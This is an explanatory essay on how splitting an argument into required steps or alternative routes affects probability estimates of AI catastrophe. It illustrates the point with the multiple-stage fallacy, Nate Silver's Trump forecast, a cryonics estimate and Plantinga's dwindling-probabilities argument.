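# How dividing an argument into parts changes estimates of AI risk

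## What it means to divide an argument, and why the division should not matter

People often express the risk from artificial intelligence as a single probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some estimate this probability directly. Others divide the case for catastrophe into smaller claims, judge how likely each one is, and combine the results by the rules of probability. Engineers do something similar when they work out how likely a plant or an aircraft is to fail. The method is especially attractive for AI because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. But the result often changes depending on how the case is divided.

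Suppose two people have read the same papers and accept the same case for an AI catastrophe. One divides it into two premises, gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and reports 35%. The other divides it into ten premises, feels fairly sure of each, gives every one 0.8, and reports 11%. By the rules of probability, the number of premises should not change the result. Such estimates became headline news in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% (Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). A reader of the headline cannot tell whether such a figure came from one judgment, two or ten.

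### Arguments, premises and sub-arguments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. The premises can guarantee the conclusion, so that it cannot be false if they are true, or they can only make it more probable. Writing on AI risk freely mixes these two kinds of support, which causes much of the confusion about dividing arguments.

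*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives an example of the first kind. Its first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and its second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Together, the premises imply that AI systems will destroy humanity. The paper defines "extremely powerful" as having the capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. This definition matters for the arithmetic because it rules out an AI catastrophe in which the first premise is false.

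Premises usually need a defence of their own. Hitchcock, in *The Concept of an Argument*, calls an argument for a reason in a larger argument a sub-argument, and he sets no limit on how deep the nesting can go. He also points out that several arguments for the same target do not make up a single argument, which people who count premises tend to miss. Cappelen and colleagues, for instance, give three reasons to doubt that scientific barriers will keep AI weak: AI systems could improve other AI systems, millions of merely human-level systems could be dangerous enough, and recent progress suggests that human-level systems are coming. These reasons all bear on premise one, so they make the case longer without adding three more conditions that must hold for catastrophe to occur.

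### Steps, routes and evidence

So a long list of sub-claims may be a list of quite different things, and the arithmetic depends on which.

A step is a sub-claim that must be true for a path to reach the conclusion. Forecasters multiply the probabilities of steps, so the result can be no higher than the probability of the least likely step. The standard example is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, which lists six conditions that must all hold for the catastrophe to occur. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, calls this a conjunctive model and compares it with a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who names several conditions that could each cause the catastrophe. Each of Soares's conditions is a route, which means it is enough by itself to make the conclusion true. Forecasters add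 the probabilities of routes, after removing overlaps, so the total is at least the probability of the most likely route.

The EA Forum page describes both models as simplifications, and in practice one is nested inside the other. For example, a disaster might occur if A and B are both true, or if C is true. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* proposes one such nesting, in which any particular project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) ends in catastrophe only if several conditions hold, but the whole series of projects over time creates many chances for catastrophe.

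Evidence makes a claim more probable without being part of how the claim would come true. *Convergent argumentation*, a dictionary entry from the French research laboratory ICAR, gives an example: my computer is getting old, my favourite brand is on discount, and I have just had a bonus, so I will buy a new one. Each reason may be weak alone, but together they make a stronger case. Multiplying their probabilities as if the reasons were steps would make the purchase seem less likely with each good reason added.

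Suppose that either of two pieces of evidence, alone, would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 70%. If the two are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false, together they raise it to about 84%. We get this figure by adding their weights of evidence, where the weight of each piece is the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds. Multiplying the two probabilities would incorrectly give 49%, and adding them would give 140%.

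### The chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. Numerically, it is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that A is true. Turning that definition round gives the probability of two steps, and repeating the move gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Every factor after the first is conditional on all the steps before it. A forecaster can replace P(B given A) with P(B) only when A and B are independent, meaning that learning one is true does not change the probability of the other.

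The best-known case of wrongly multiplying probabilities as if events were independent comes from a British courtroom. Two of Sally Clark's babies had died, and a pediatrician multiplied the probability of one crib death, 1 in 8,500, by itself to get about 1 in 73 million for two. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* points out that such deaths appear to run in families, through shared genes or a shared environment. If one death in a family raised the chance of a second to, say, 1 in 100, the probability of both would be 1 in 850,000.

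The same issue arises with AI safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a 2025 paper, compares one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with a stack of techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If ten such techniques fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is one in ten billion. But if whatever defeats one technique defeats the rest, that probability is 0.1, ten times that of the single technique. The chain rule covers both cases and everything between them, because it uses the probability that the second technique fails given that the first has failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, treats human extinction, the collapse of civilization and the loss of human agency as separate endpoints. It does not multiply its probabilities of avoiding them, because it does not assume that they are independent in the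 sense that multiplication requires.

Premises that contain an "if" can cause another error. Logicians often read "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. Suppose AI has a 0.5 probability of becoming extremely powerful, and the probability of catastrophe given that it does is 0.2. The sentence "if AI becomes extremely powerful, there will be a catastrophe" is then false only when AI becomes extremely powerful and no catastrophe follows. That has probability 0.4, so the sentence has probability 0.6. Someone who multiplies 0.5 by 0.6 gets 30%, but the right answer is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The chain rule uses the conditional probability, and a person who asks "how likely is it that premise two is true?" may well be thinking of the probability of the if-sentence.

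Since no conditional probability exceeds 1, adding a step can never raise the overall probability. But people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a bare one, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken, bright woman named Linda, and many people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. An AI catastrophe scenario can likewise seem more credible when it includes a named cause and a plausible date, although each detail is one more thing that has to be true.

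### The addition rule

For two routes, the probability that at least one of them comes true is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term removes the overlap, because otherwise every future in which both routes come true would count twice. For three routes, one adds the three probabilities, subtracts the three pairwise overlaps, and adds back the overlap of all three, which the subtraction removed one time too many. The number of terms grows quickly as routes are added. If the routes form a partition of the catastrophe, meaning that they exclude one another and together cover all of it, no correction is needed and the probabilities simply add up.

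Any list of overlapping routes can be made exclusive by counting the first route in full, the second only in futures where the first does not occur, and the third only where neither of the others does. Cappelen and colleagues explain this with a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue by boat. If both send a boat, it hardly matters which company gets the credit, so the useful estimate for the second company is how likely it is to send a boat when the first has not.

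### Why every division gives the same total

The two rules together determine the total. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, 10 of which contain an AI catastrophe. AI becomes extremely powerful in 50 of them, including all 10 catastrophes. The two-step division therefore multiplies 50 out of 100 by 10 out of 50, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

We can add a step in the middle. In 25 of those 50 futures, the powerful systems have goals that conflict with human ones, and all 10 catastrophes are again among them. The steps are now 50 out of 100, 25 out of 50 and 10 out of 25, or 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4. We could instead sort the catastrophes by speed, with a sudden takeover in 6 futures and a gradual loss of control in the other 4.

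| Division | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct estimate) | 10 out of 100 | 10% |
| Two steps | 0.5 × 0.2 | 10% |
| Three steps | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 10% |
| Two exclusive routes | 0.06 + 0.04 | 10% |

The agreement holds for any numbers. Written as fractions, the three steps are 50/100 × 25/50 × 10/25, and the 50s and 25s cancel to leave 10/100. By the definition of conditional probability, the denominator of each later factor is the probability that all the earlier steps happen, which is also the numerator of the factor before it. Everything between the first denominator and the last numerator therefore cancels, however many steps the forecaster inserts and in whatever order. Dividing the argument into routes also preserves the total, because sorting the 10 catastrophic futures into piles doesn't change how many there are. The proof does require that the parts together amount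 to exactly the original claim.

American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* also treats probability as the fraction of scenarios in which a machine answers yes to a question. Adding an irrelevant yes-or-no variable splits every scenario in two, which doubles all the counts but leaves the fractions unchanged.

The case for obeying these rules rests on consistency. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Probability Theory* (2003), imagined a reasoning robot and required that whenever it could reach a conclusion in more than one way, every way must give the same result. From that requirement and a few others he derived the product rule, which gives the chain rule when applied repeatedly. *The Generalized Product Rule* isolates the assumption that matters most here, that regrouping the parts does not change the value of the whole. Richard Cox had proved before Jaynes that any consistent implementation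 of probabilistic reasoning must follow the sum and product rules. *Manipulating probabilities*, Nuclear TALENT's lecture notes for physicists, starts from Cox's result.

So it is close to an axiom that the total probability should not depend on how an argument is divided, and meeting this requirement takes the familiar rules of probability. A person whose total changes with the division has given one event two probabilities and must give up at least one of them.

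A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong, even after arriving at 10% by all four lines of the table. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, as telling the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The proof also covers only divisions of the same claim. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, observes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Hubinger's figure was for the death of all humans within ten years, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and also count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy. Those two numbers could differ widely even if everyone divided their arguments correctly.

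### Steps to catastrophe, routes to survival

People who think catastrophe unlikely tend to stress how many things would have to go wrong, while people who think it likely tend to stress how many things would have to go right. One can turn either account into the other by negation, so they need not be rival models of the world. If catastrophe requires A, B and C, then survival requires only that at least one of them fail.

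Cappelen and colleagues build their whole analysis on this. They describe four survival stories, two in which premise one fails and two in which premise two fails:

- scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- powerful AI systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity;
- people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

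Destruction requires all four stories to fail. The philosophers compare this to tossing up to four biased coins in turn, with humanity surviving as soon as one lands heads. If each story has a 50% chance of succeeding, given that those before it failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The probability of survival is therefore 93.75%, which is also the sum of the chances that humanity survives through each story: 50% for the first, 25% for the second (because the first must have failed), 12.5% for the third and 6.25% for the fourth.

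Several routes to catastrophe can also be translated into steps to survival, because humanity must avoid every route. In the table, the exclusive routes have probabilities of 6% and 4%. The chance of avoiding the first is 0.94, and the chance of avoiding the second, given that the first did not happen, is 0.90 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.957. Multiplying these gives a 0.90 chance of avoiding both.

*A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports that discussants of a forecasting model wanted to balance pessimistic views, on which survival is conjunctive, against optimistic views, on which it is disjunctive. These descriptions don't logically conflict, because one person can describe the same set of beliefs either way. The real disagreement must be about which events could cause or prevent catastrophe, and how probable they are. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* makes a similar point, warning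 that arguing over the form may distract from the probabilities of the individual parts.

The choice of side does affect how the argument looks. Cappelen and colleagues prefer survival stories partly because they shift the burden of proof to the sceptic, who has to explain how humanity will survive instead of merely calling the stories of destruction speculative. The choice can also change the apparent size of a disagreement. Their "strong optimist" gives each survival story 90% and arrives at a 0.01% chance of destruction, while their "pessimist" gives each 10% and arrives at about 66%. They write that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio between the two chances of destruction. The chances of survival are 99.99% and 34.39%, which differ by a factor of only about 2.9.

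Safety engineers can model a system by the combinations of failed components that stop it or by the combinations of working components that keep it running. For ordinary systems, the two models give the same result. Engineers often prefer to start with failures anyway, because analysts who think about failures tend to notice more of their causes.

### Where a change in the number comes from

So dividing an argument does not by itself raise or lower an estimate. If the total changes, part of the division is faulty, and the 100 futures show how each fault works.

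A division can omit some of the ways the conclusion could come true. Suppose that in 3 of the 10 catastrophic futures the AI systems had no conflicting goals and people used obedient systems to destroy humanity. The three-step division would then capture only 7 catastrophes, and a forecaster who stopped there would report 7%. The other 3% is the remainder, the probability that the conclusion comes true in a way the division does not list. When a division lists the ways humanity could survive instead, an omission makes destruction look more likely than it is. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that one could add an entry for "other survival stories". In a reply to them, *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that any estimate of this kind suffers from what he calls state-space uncertainty, roughly doubt about whether the list of possibilities is the right one.

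Adding the parts can also count some futures twice. Suppose that, out of 100 possible futures, 6 have a catastrophe involving military systems, 6 have one involving an engineered virus, and 2 of these involve both. A forecaster who adds 6 and 6 reports 12%, when the correct total is 10%.

The parts can also be right while the probabilities assigned to them are wrong. This is the most likely explanation for why the two people at the start agree about the story but report 35% and 11%. The ten-premise version needs an average conditional probability of about 0.90 per step to reach 35%, and the second person used 0.80. That difference is hard to notice when judging a single premise, but over ten premises it reduces the total by more than two thirds. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a low probability by listing many stages and multiplying badly judged numbers.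 Long lists of routes to an outcome can lead to the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Psychologists have found that merely unpacking a general description into specific cases can raise the probability people give it.

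## Dividing a claim into steps that must all hold

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance or less at each. Six 50% chances multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had got through four of the stages, and Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his pessimism about AI, made the forecast his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Trump later won the nomination.

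### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky describes several errors, any of which can make the product too low:

- The forecaster multiplies unconditional probabilities. Silver's number for the fifth stage should have described a Trump who had already won the first four, and Yudkowsky suspects that Silver was still picturing the Trump of August 2015.
- The forecaster remembers to suppose that the earlier steps came true, but changes the later numbers too little. Imagining that Trump has won four stages moves people less than watching him do it.
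- The forecaster leaves out alternative paths, so that some of the listed steps don't really have to happen.
- The forecaster gives every step a middling probability. With enough steps, this drives any claim toward zero.
- A sceptic who wants a low number has a reason to list more steps.

Silver's numbers implied that Trump, after surviving four stages, would have a 25% chance of surviving the other two. Prediction markets, where traders bet on events, put that chance at 74%. This is roughly equivalent to a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and, if he did, an 80% chance of winning the convention. Yudkowsky remarks that anyone who gave such numbers without a market to support them would have sounded overconfident.

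At first he did not think that alternative paths mattered much in Silver's case. A later version of the essay, Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, points out that they mattered a little. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place. If winning the fifth stage nearly guarantees winning the sixth, the conditional probability of the sixth is close to 1, and the product rises from 1.6% to about 3%.

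### How much one nomination proves

This example proves little. Events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, and Yudkowsky picked this forecast when it was already going wrong. Among all published six-stage forecasts, we should expect a few to look badly wrong even if every forecaster was perfectly calibrated. Arbital concedes that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low probability in advance.

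*Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang 2016) reports that Silver later decided his starting figure should have been 10 to 12%. Trump's victory favours a forecast of 11% over one of 2% by a factor of 5.5, but anyone who had found the 2% forecast ten times as credible beforehand should still prefer it. The correction looks small when spread over the six stages. If the revised figure is right, Silver should have given each stage a 69% chance instead of 50%, since six chances of 69% multiply to about 11%.

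Sam Wang, who ran a competing election forecast at Princeton, explained the error differently. He thought the data had pointed toward Trump for a long time, and that Silver had gone beyond the data and (in Silver's own words) "acted like a pundit". If Wang was right, the problem was how Silver arrived at the 50% estimates, and a pundit's direct estimate might have been just as bad.

Silver did not stick to his stages either. New America's *Democracy's Revenge* reports that he raised Trump's chances to about 5% a month later, and Fortune (2016) puts his estimate at 12 or 13% in early January. Iowa and New Hampshire had not voted yet, so four stages remained, and a 50% chance of passing each would give Trump only about a 6% chance of passing them all. Silver must therefore have put Trump's chances above 50% in at least some of those stages by January. Yudkowsky objects that the original forecast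 should already have accounted for that revision.

The market price is better evidence against Silver than the final result, because it tests the last two stages separately. But the traders knew not only that Trump had survived the first four stages but also how easily he had done it. Suppose that three in ten of the ways he could have got that far gave him a 74% chance of surviving the last two stages, and the rest gave him a 4% chance. Silver's 25% would then have been right on average, and Trump's actual path would have been one of the better ones.

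### Supposing that the earlier steps came true

The word "fallacy" led some readers to think that multiplying stages is a mistake in itself. Others then coined "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that the chain rule of probability is false. Since the chain rule is a theorem, any error in Silver's 2% estimate must come from the six numbers or from the assumption that Trump needed to pass all six stages.

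Besides criticizing the inputs, Yudkowsky advises against this style of reasoning altogether. Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology", since even Silver couldn't make it work. The errors he lists don't justify this advice. It is good advice only if people do better when they judge the whole claim directly, and direct estimates have errors too.

Still, conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, and mistakes in them can greatly change the result. Suppose a jar holds 100 jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal chances. Each bean, considered alone, has a 1/3 chance of being blue. Someone who multiplies 1/3 by itself 100 times will conclude that drawing 100 blue beans is practically impossible. The right answer is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, the others must be too. Similarly, a sceptic could once have listed everything a program would have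 to master to make pictures that people enjoy, such as hands, birds, composition and which colours go together. Multiplying the chances of mastering each one separately would have given a probability near zero. Image generators now make such pictures because the same training improved all these skills together.

Most forecasts fall somewhere between the jar and a series of coin tosses. Suppose a forecaster has 90% confidence in a view that gives each of six steps a 50% chance, and 10% confidence in a rival view that gives each step a 90% chance. The forecaster's probability for each step alone is 54%, and multiplying six of those gives 2.5%. But each success makes the rival view more credible, so the correct conditional probabilities are 54%, 57%, 61%, 66%, 72% and 77%, and their product is 6.7%. After four successes, confidence in the rival view has risen from 10% to 54%, and the chance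 of completing the last two steps is 55%, compared with 29% if the unconditional probabilities are used.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post by AronT on the forum LessWrong, argues that multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives too low a result mainly because one person's judgments about different steps come from the same habits of thought. AronT thinks that people make too much of paths to the conclusion that the list leaves out, because the conclusion usually does require most of the listed premises. Someone who expects technology to change gradually may use that expectation to doubt that AI systems will be hard to control, and then use it again to doubt that they could take over quickly. When they suppose that the first doubt is mistaken, they should also become less confident that change will be gradual, but in practice people revise only the one judgment. The answers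 that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for different steps were mostly positively correlated, which hints at this problem.

AronT adds that people usually calculate the probability of an AI takeover because someone else thinks it is high. If the early steps come true against the forecaster's expectations, that is evidence for the other person's whole way of thinking, including the parts the forecaster doesn't understand. AronT compares this to a trader who bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on three successive days and loses each time. The trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing on the fourth day, even if the reasons for the four bets were unrelated.

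A mathematical version of this uses an idealised reasoner called a logical inductor. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it computes, so that no practical betting strategy could win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a fast computer program prints an endless series of statements, all consistent with the axioms the reasoner starts from. *Multiple stages of fallacy* concludes that the reasoner's probability for the next statement, given that the first n are true, approaches 1 as n grows. This holds however unlikely each statement seemed by itself, and even if the reasoner has no idea why the program is right.

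The result applies only in the limit. It gives no rate, so a forecaster can't use it to decide how much to trust a rival view on the sixth step after five successes. It also assumes that one simple procedure produces all the statements, whereas the sceptic chooses the stages on the list, and the rival view may not include predictions about most of them. Starting probabilities matter a great deal when the list is short. If the forecaster in the earlier example had given the rival view 1% instead of 10%, four successes would have raised it only to about 10%, and the chance that the last two steps both held would have been 30%.

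Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give a total that is too high. Treating the steps as independent makes the total too low only when they tend to succeed together. Sometimes success at one step makes the next less likely, as when an AI accident that does great damage might prompt governments to prevent a worse one. A forecaster can also overestimate every step. Someone who gives six steps a probability of 0.8 each, when 0.4 is correct, reports 26% instead of 0.4%. That is 64 times too high, because doubling all six probabilities multiplies the total by 64. A single mistaken belief about how powerful AI systems can become might well inflate the estimates for several steps.

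### The pull toward the middle

A forecaster who correctly assumes the earlier steps are true when estimating each later one can still give probabilities that are too low. Suppose a claim's correct probability is 0.9, and someone who wants it to look doubtful divides it into 24 sub-claims that must all hold. A cautious forecaster might give each one 0.95, which sounds confident enough, but the product is 0.29. Getting 0.9 would take an average of about 0.996 per step, or roughly one failure in 230, and few people feel comfortable being that confident about anything contentious.

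The same trick can equally support pessimism. If humanity survives only when 24 things all go right, and each has a 95% chance of going right given that the earlier ones did, humanity has a 29% chance of survival.

We can model the habit with a simple formula:

stated value = 0.9 × true value + 0.05

A person who follows this formula reports a probability of 50% as 50%, 100% as 95%, and 0% as 5%. The table shows the results for three claims, each judged as a whole and then in equal steps, with the formula applied to every conditional probability.

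| True probability | Judged whole | 3 steps | 6 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 67% | 26% |
| 20% | 23% | 19% | 16% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.27% | 0.14% | 0.04% |

The numbers fall along every row, as they always will under this formula. If two steps have true probabilities a and b, judging them together gives a higher total than judging them separately, by 0.0475 − 0.045(a + b) + 0.09ab. This difference is always at least 0.0025, its value when one step is certain and the other impossible.

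Whether this fall improves the estimate depends on whether the direct estimate was too high or too low. For the 90% claim, the direct estimate is already too low, and every further step makes it worse. For the 0.1% claim, the direct estimate is about fifty times too high, because the formula never goes below 5%. Dividing that claim into three steps of 10%, each judged at 14%, lowers the estimate to 0.27%, which is much closer to the true 0.1%. Dividing the 20% claim into a few steps improves the estimate, but dividing it into many makes it worse.

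The pull toward 50% doesn't change the estimate for a step whose true probability is 50%. If the forecaster divides the 0.1% claim into ten equal steps, each has a probability of almost exactly 50%, so the product is about right. With more steps, each one's true probability is above 50%, so the pull lowers the estimates, and by 24 steps the total is less than half of what it should be. A person with this habit therefore tends to underestimate the total when each step is likely and overestimate it when each step is unlikely. Cases for AI risk often consist of steps that their defenders consider likely, which may explain why those defenders complain about the multiple-stage fallacy more than anyone else.

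The formula can't show whether Silver made this mistake, because it leaves an estimate of 50% unchanged. A much stronger pull, in which the forecaster says 50% whenever the answer is unclear, would also produce six estimates of 50%, so the numbers alone don't show whether he considered each one carefully.

A motivated sceptic can lower our forecaster's estimate by dividing a claim into more steps, without lying about any of them. Because the forecaster never gives a step more than 95%, even a claim that is certainly true falls to 60% in ten steps and 8% in fifty. Real people's answers may not follow a straight line as the forecaster's do, and only experiments can show whether division makes their estimates more accurate on the whole.

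### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky was harshest about a blog post on cryonics, the practice of freezing people's brains after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He called the post "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". It is a good test of his charge because its author responded to him.

Kaufman (2011), in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, wanted to decide whether to sign up for cryonics, which would cost him about $300 a year. He would pay at most $10,000 a year if it were certain to work, so he needed at least a 1 in 33 chance of success. Friends had given him guesses from 1 in 2 down to less than 1 in a million, without reasons. He therefore listed everything that could go wrong in freezing him, keeping him frozen and reviving him (probably as a computer simulation), and estimated how likely each problem was.

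A year later, Kaufman cut the list to 24 questions and put them to some friends. The six people's answers, including his own, implied overall chances of success ranging from 65% down to his 1 in 1,500 (Kaufman 2012, *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*).

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman responds to Yudkowsky's points one at a time. He says his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the original post had explained. His number for the cryonics company going out of business covered only futures in which society had not collapsed first. He had also considered other paths and found them negligible. He gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect the brain during freezing are so toxic. He also denies being a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had fixed his threshold before building the model.

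He admits to an early mistake involving the pull toward the middle. His first version had so many entries marked "other" that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for unspecified reasons. He says he had fixed this by the later version.

Kelly, another passenger on the bus, answered the same 24 questions and came out at 65%, an average of about 98% per step, so a long list does not force a low total. Kaufman's own result depended heavily on one extreme answer. After reading a neuroscientist's account of the damage to synapses, he gave a 95% chance that current freezing methods fail to preserve everything that matters, while the others' answers ranged from 0 to 60%. Julia's total was 1 in 23, about 65 times as high as his. She left a 40% chance of success on the freezing question and he left 5%, which accounts for a factor of 8. The other 23 questions together account for another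 factor of 8, and answers too close to the middle may still have lowered his total there.

Kaufman concedes that it is difficult to imagine that the earlier steps came true, and calls this a real downside of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously. He had tried to allow for it, for example by giving a low probability to simulations being too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. But the person who reposted Yudkowsky's essay on the EA Forum pointed out a dependence between steps that this adjustment misses. By that person's reading, Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and the storage would both go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would make it more likely that somebody develops the technology to read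 the brains. One surprise early in the list should therefore have lowered nearly all of the later probabilities of failure, and it is doubtful that anyone could make such adjustments properly across two dozen or more questions.

*What is the probability of cryonics working?*, a post on a cryonics blog, reports a direct estimate from 436 users of the forecasting site Metaculus. They collectively gave a 5.8% chance that a person frozen today would wake up with mind and memory intact. That is nearly ninety times Kaufman's figure, though well within the range from the bus. It can't show that his figure was too low, because if the Metaculus users followed the formula above, they would give 5.8% to something whose true probability was 0.9%. Their direct judgment was also unstable, since the same crowd's estimate had been around 30% in 2021.

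Kaufman also defends the method in general, using the example of conversion funnels. To predict how many visitors to its website will buy something, a business estimates the share who complete each step along the way and multiplies those shares. He says this works far better than guessing the overall rate, and no doubt it does for a business, which can count how many people complete each step. With cryonics or AI takeover, there is nothing to count. He also objects, more convincingly, that Yudkowsky had offered two examples of the method failing, when it would take many more to know whether it usually helps or hurts.

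### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion had much of this argument some fifteen years earlier. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga used what he called the principle of dwindling probabilities against attempts to establish Christianity from historical evidence. His main target was Richard Swinburne, who had made one of the most careful attempts. Swinburne (2004), in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, lays out the chain. It begins from background knowledge, meaning what we know apart from theism, and has six steps:

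1. God exists.
2. God would make some kind of revelation to humankind.
3. Jesus's teachings were such that people could sensibly extend them into the central Christian doctrines.
4. Jesus rose from the dead.
5. In raising Jesus, God endorsed his teachings.
6. Jesus founded a church to interpret those teachings, the church still teaches the doctrines, and God preserves it from error.

Plantinga avoided the most basic error on Yudkowsky's list by making each probability conditional on all the earlier steps. He chose values of around 0.8 or 0.9, which he considered generous, and their product was 0.35.

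Plantinga (2001), himself a Christian, explains in *Rationality and public evidence* that the historical arguments do not even show that Christian belief is more likely than not on publicly available evidence. In his view this is no objection to the belief, because faith has another source. Even a probability of 0.9 would not be enough for faith as he understood it. Someone who hears a forecast of a 90% chance of rain should believe that rain is very likely, which is different from believing that it will rain.

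Swinburne first replies that the doctrines could be true even if some of the steps are false. God might, for example, have endorsed the teaching of the church without endorsing everything in the teaching of Jesus. So 0.35 is only a lower limit on the probability of the doctrines, as Plantinga acknowledged in passing. This doesn't show how much higher the probability is, and Swinburne grants that his own example isn't very probable.

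He also denies that a long chain of steps must end in a low probability. Suppose that 90 widgets, drawn at random from a batch of 100, are all red. It seems reasonable to give a probability of 0.9 to the claim that the whole batch is red. But that claim is a chain of ten steps, one for each remaining widget, so the steps must average about 0.99. A rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace gives similar numbers: after n red widgets in a row, the probability that the next one is red is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chain is then 91/92 × 92/93 × … × 100/101, which simplifies to 91/101, or about 0.90. Someone who had capped each step at 0.95 to avoid overconfidence would have reported 0.60.

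The reply associated with Timothy and Lydia McGrew objects to the first step. If the resurrection was an act of God, it can't be more probable than God's existence. Plantinga estimated the probability of God's existence from general background knowledge and used it to limit the probability of every later step. Lydia McGrew (2018) argues in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* that this confuses a prior probability, assigned before considering the specific evidence, with a posterior probability, assigned afterward. A broad claim limits the probability of a narrower claim that implies it only when both probabilities rest on the same evidence. Credible testimony about the resurrection raises the probability of both the resurrection and God's existence.

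For example, suppose the broad claim starts at 50% and the narrow one, which implies it, starts at 5%. We then find evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the narrow claim is true as if it is false. The narrow claim rises to 98%, far above the 50% that was its upper limit before the evidence. The broad claim rises to 99%, so it is still more probable than the narrow one.

Swinburne makes a related point, saying that his own argument introduced new evidence at each stage. He reads Plantinga as including all the evidence from the start, whereas McGrew reads him as leaving out the specific evidence. On either reading, the first number should be reconsidered. If the testimony was included, it should also count in favour of God's existence, and if it wasn't, 0.35 is not the probability given everything we know. These replies remove the reason for thinking that the total must be low, but they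 don't eliminate dwindling, because adding a step still can't raise the total on any fixed body of evidence.

Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with AI. If a forecaster multiplies an old probability that powerful AI will be built by probabilities for later steps that are based on current evidence, the result mixes old and new evidence. It also can't be higher than the old probability, whatever anyone has learned since.

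Timothy McGrew had published the objection in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004). Plantinga responded in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006), and the McGrews answered him in *On the historical argument* (2006). In 2009 Thomas Crisp tried to rescue a version of the principle. As Lydia McGrew describes it, Crisp accepted that a prior doesn't limit a posterior in general. But he argued that the resurrection can end up very probable only if God's existence does too, which requires the testimony to be much more likely if there is a god than if there isn't. Crisp saw no way to judge whether it is, because the bare claim that some god exists tells us almost nothing about what testimony to expect. He tried a ratio of 2 to 1, which raises the probability of God's existence from 50% to 67%, so the resurrection can be at most 67% probable. A ratio of 100 to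 1 would raise the probability of God's existence to 99%.

McGrew replies that a person can often tell that a ratio is large without knowing either of its parts. She imagines that she has never heard of Croatia and gets an email from a man there who wants to discuss philosophy. She doesn't know how likely such a message would be if Croatians existed, but she would be right to conclude at once that at least one exists, because the message would be so hard to explain otherwise. She thinks the testimony about Jesus is likewise almost impossible to explain if there is no god. Someone who thinks fraud or hallucination would explain it well enough will disagree, and will have to argue about what happened in Jerusalem, a question that the number of steps in Plantinga's chain doesn't help either side answer.

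## Dividing a claim into routes of which one is enough

Listing enough routes to almost any catastrophe can make it look almost certain, just as listing enough required steps can make it look unlikely. Suppose a forecaster thinks of twenty ways AI could destroy humanity and gives each a probability of only 5%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they are mutually exclusive, the chance is 100%.

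If a forecaster slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes, the total comes out far too high even though each estimate sounds reasonable. A writer on the EA Forum calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. The writer rarely sees anyone add up the probabilities, because a full list of routes would be impractically long. More often, people call a case "disjunctive" and let the listener imagine a large total. The writer adds that having many routes isn't a flaw in an argument unless someone has overestimated their probabilities.

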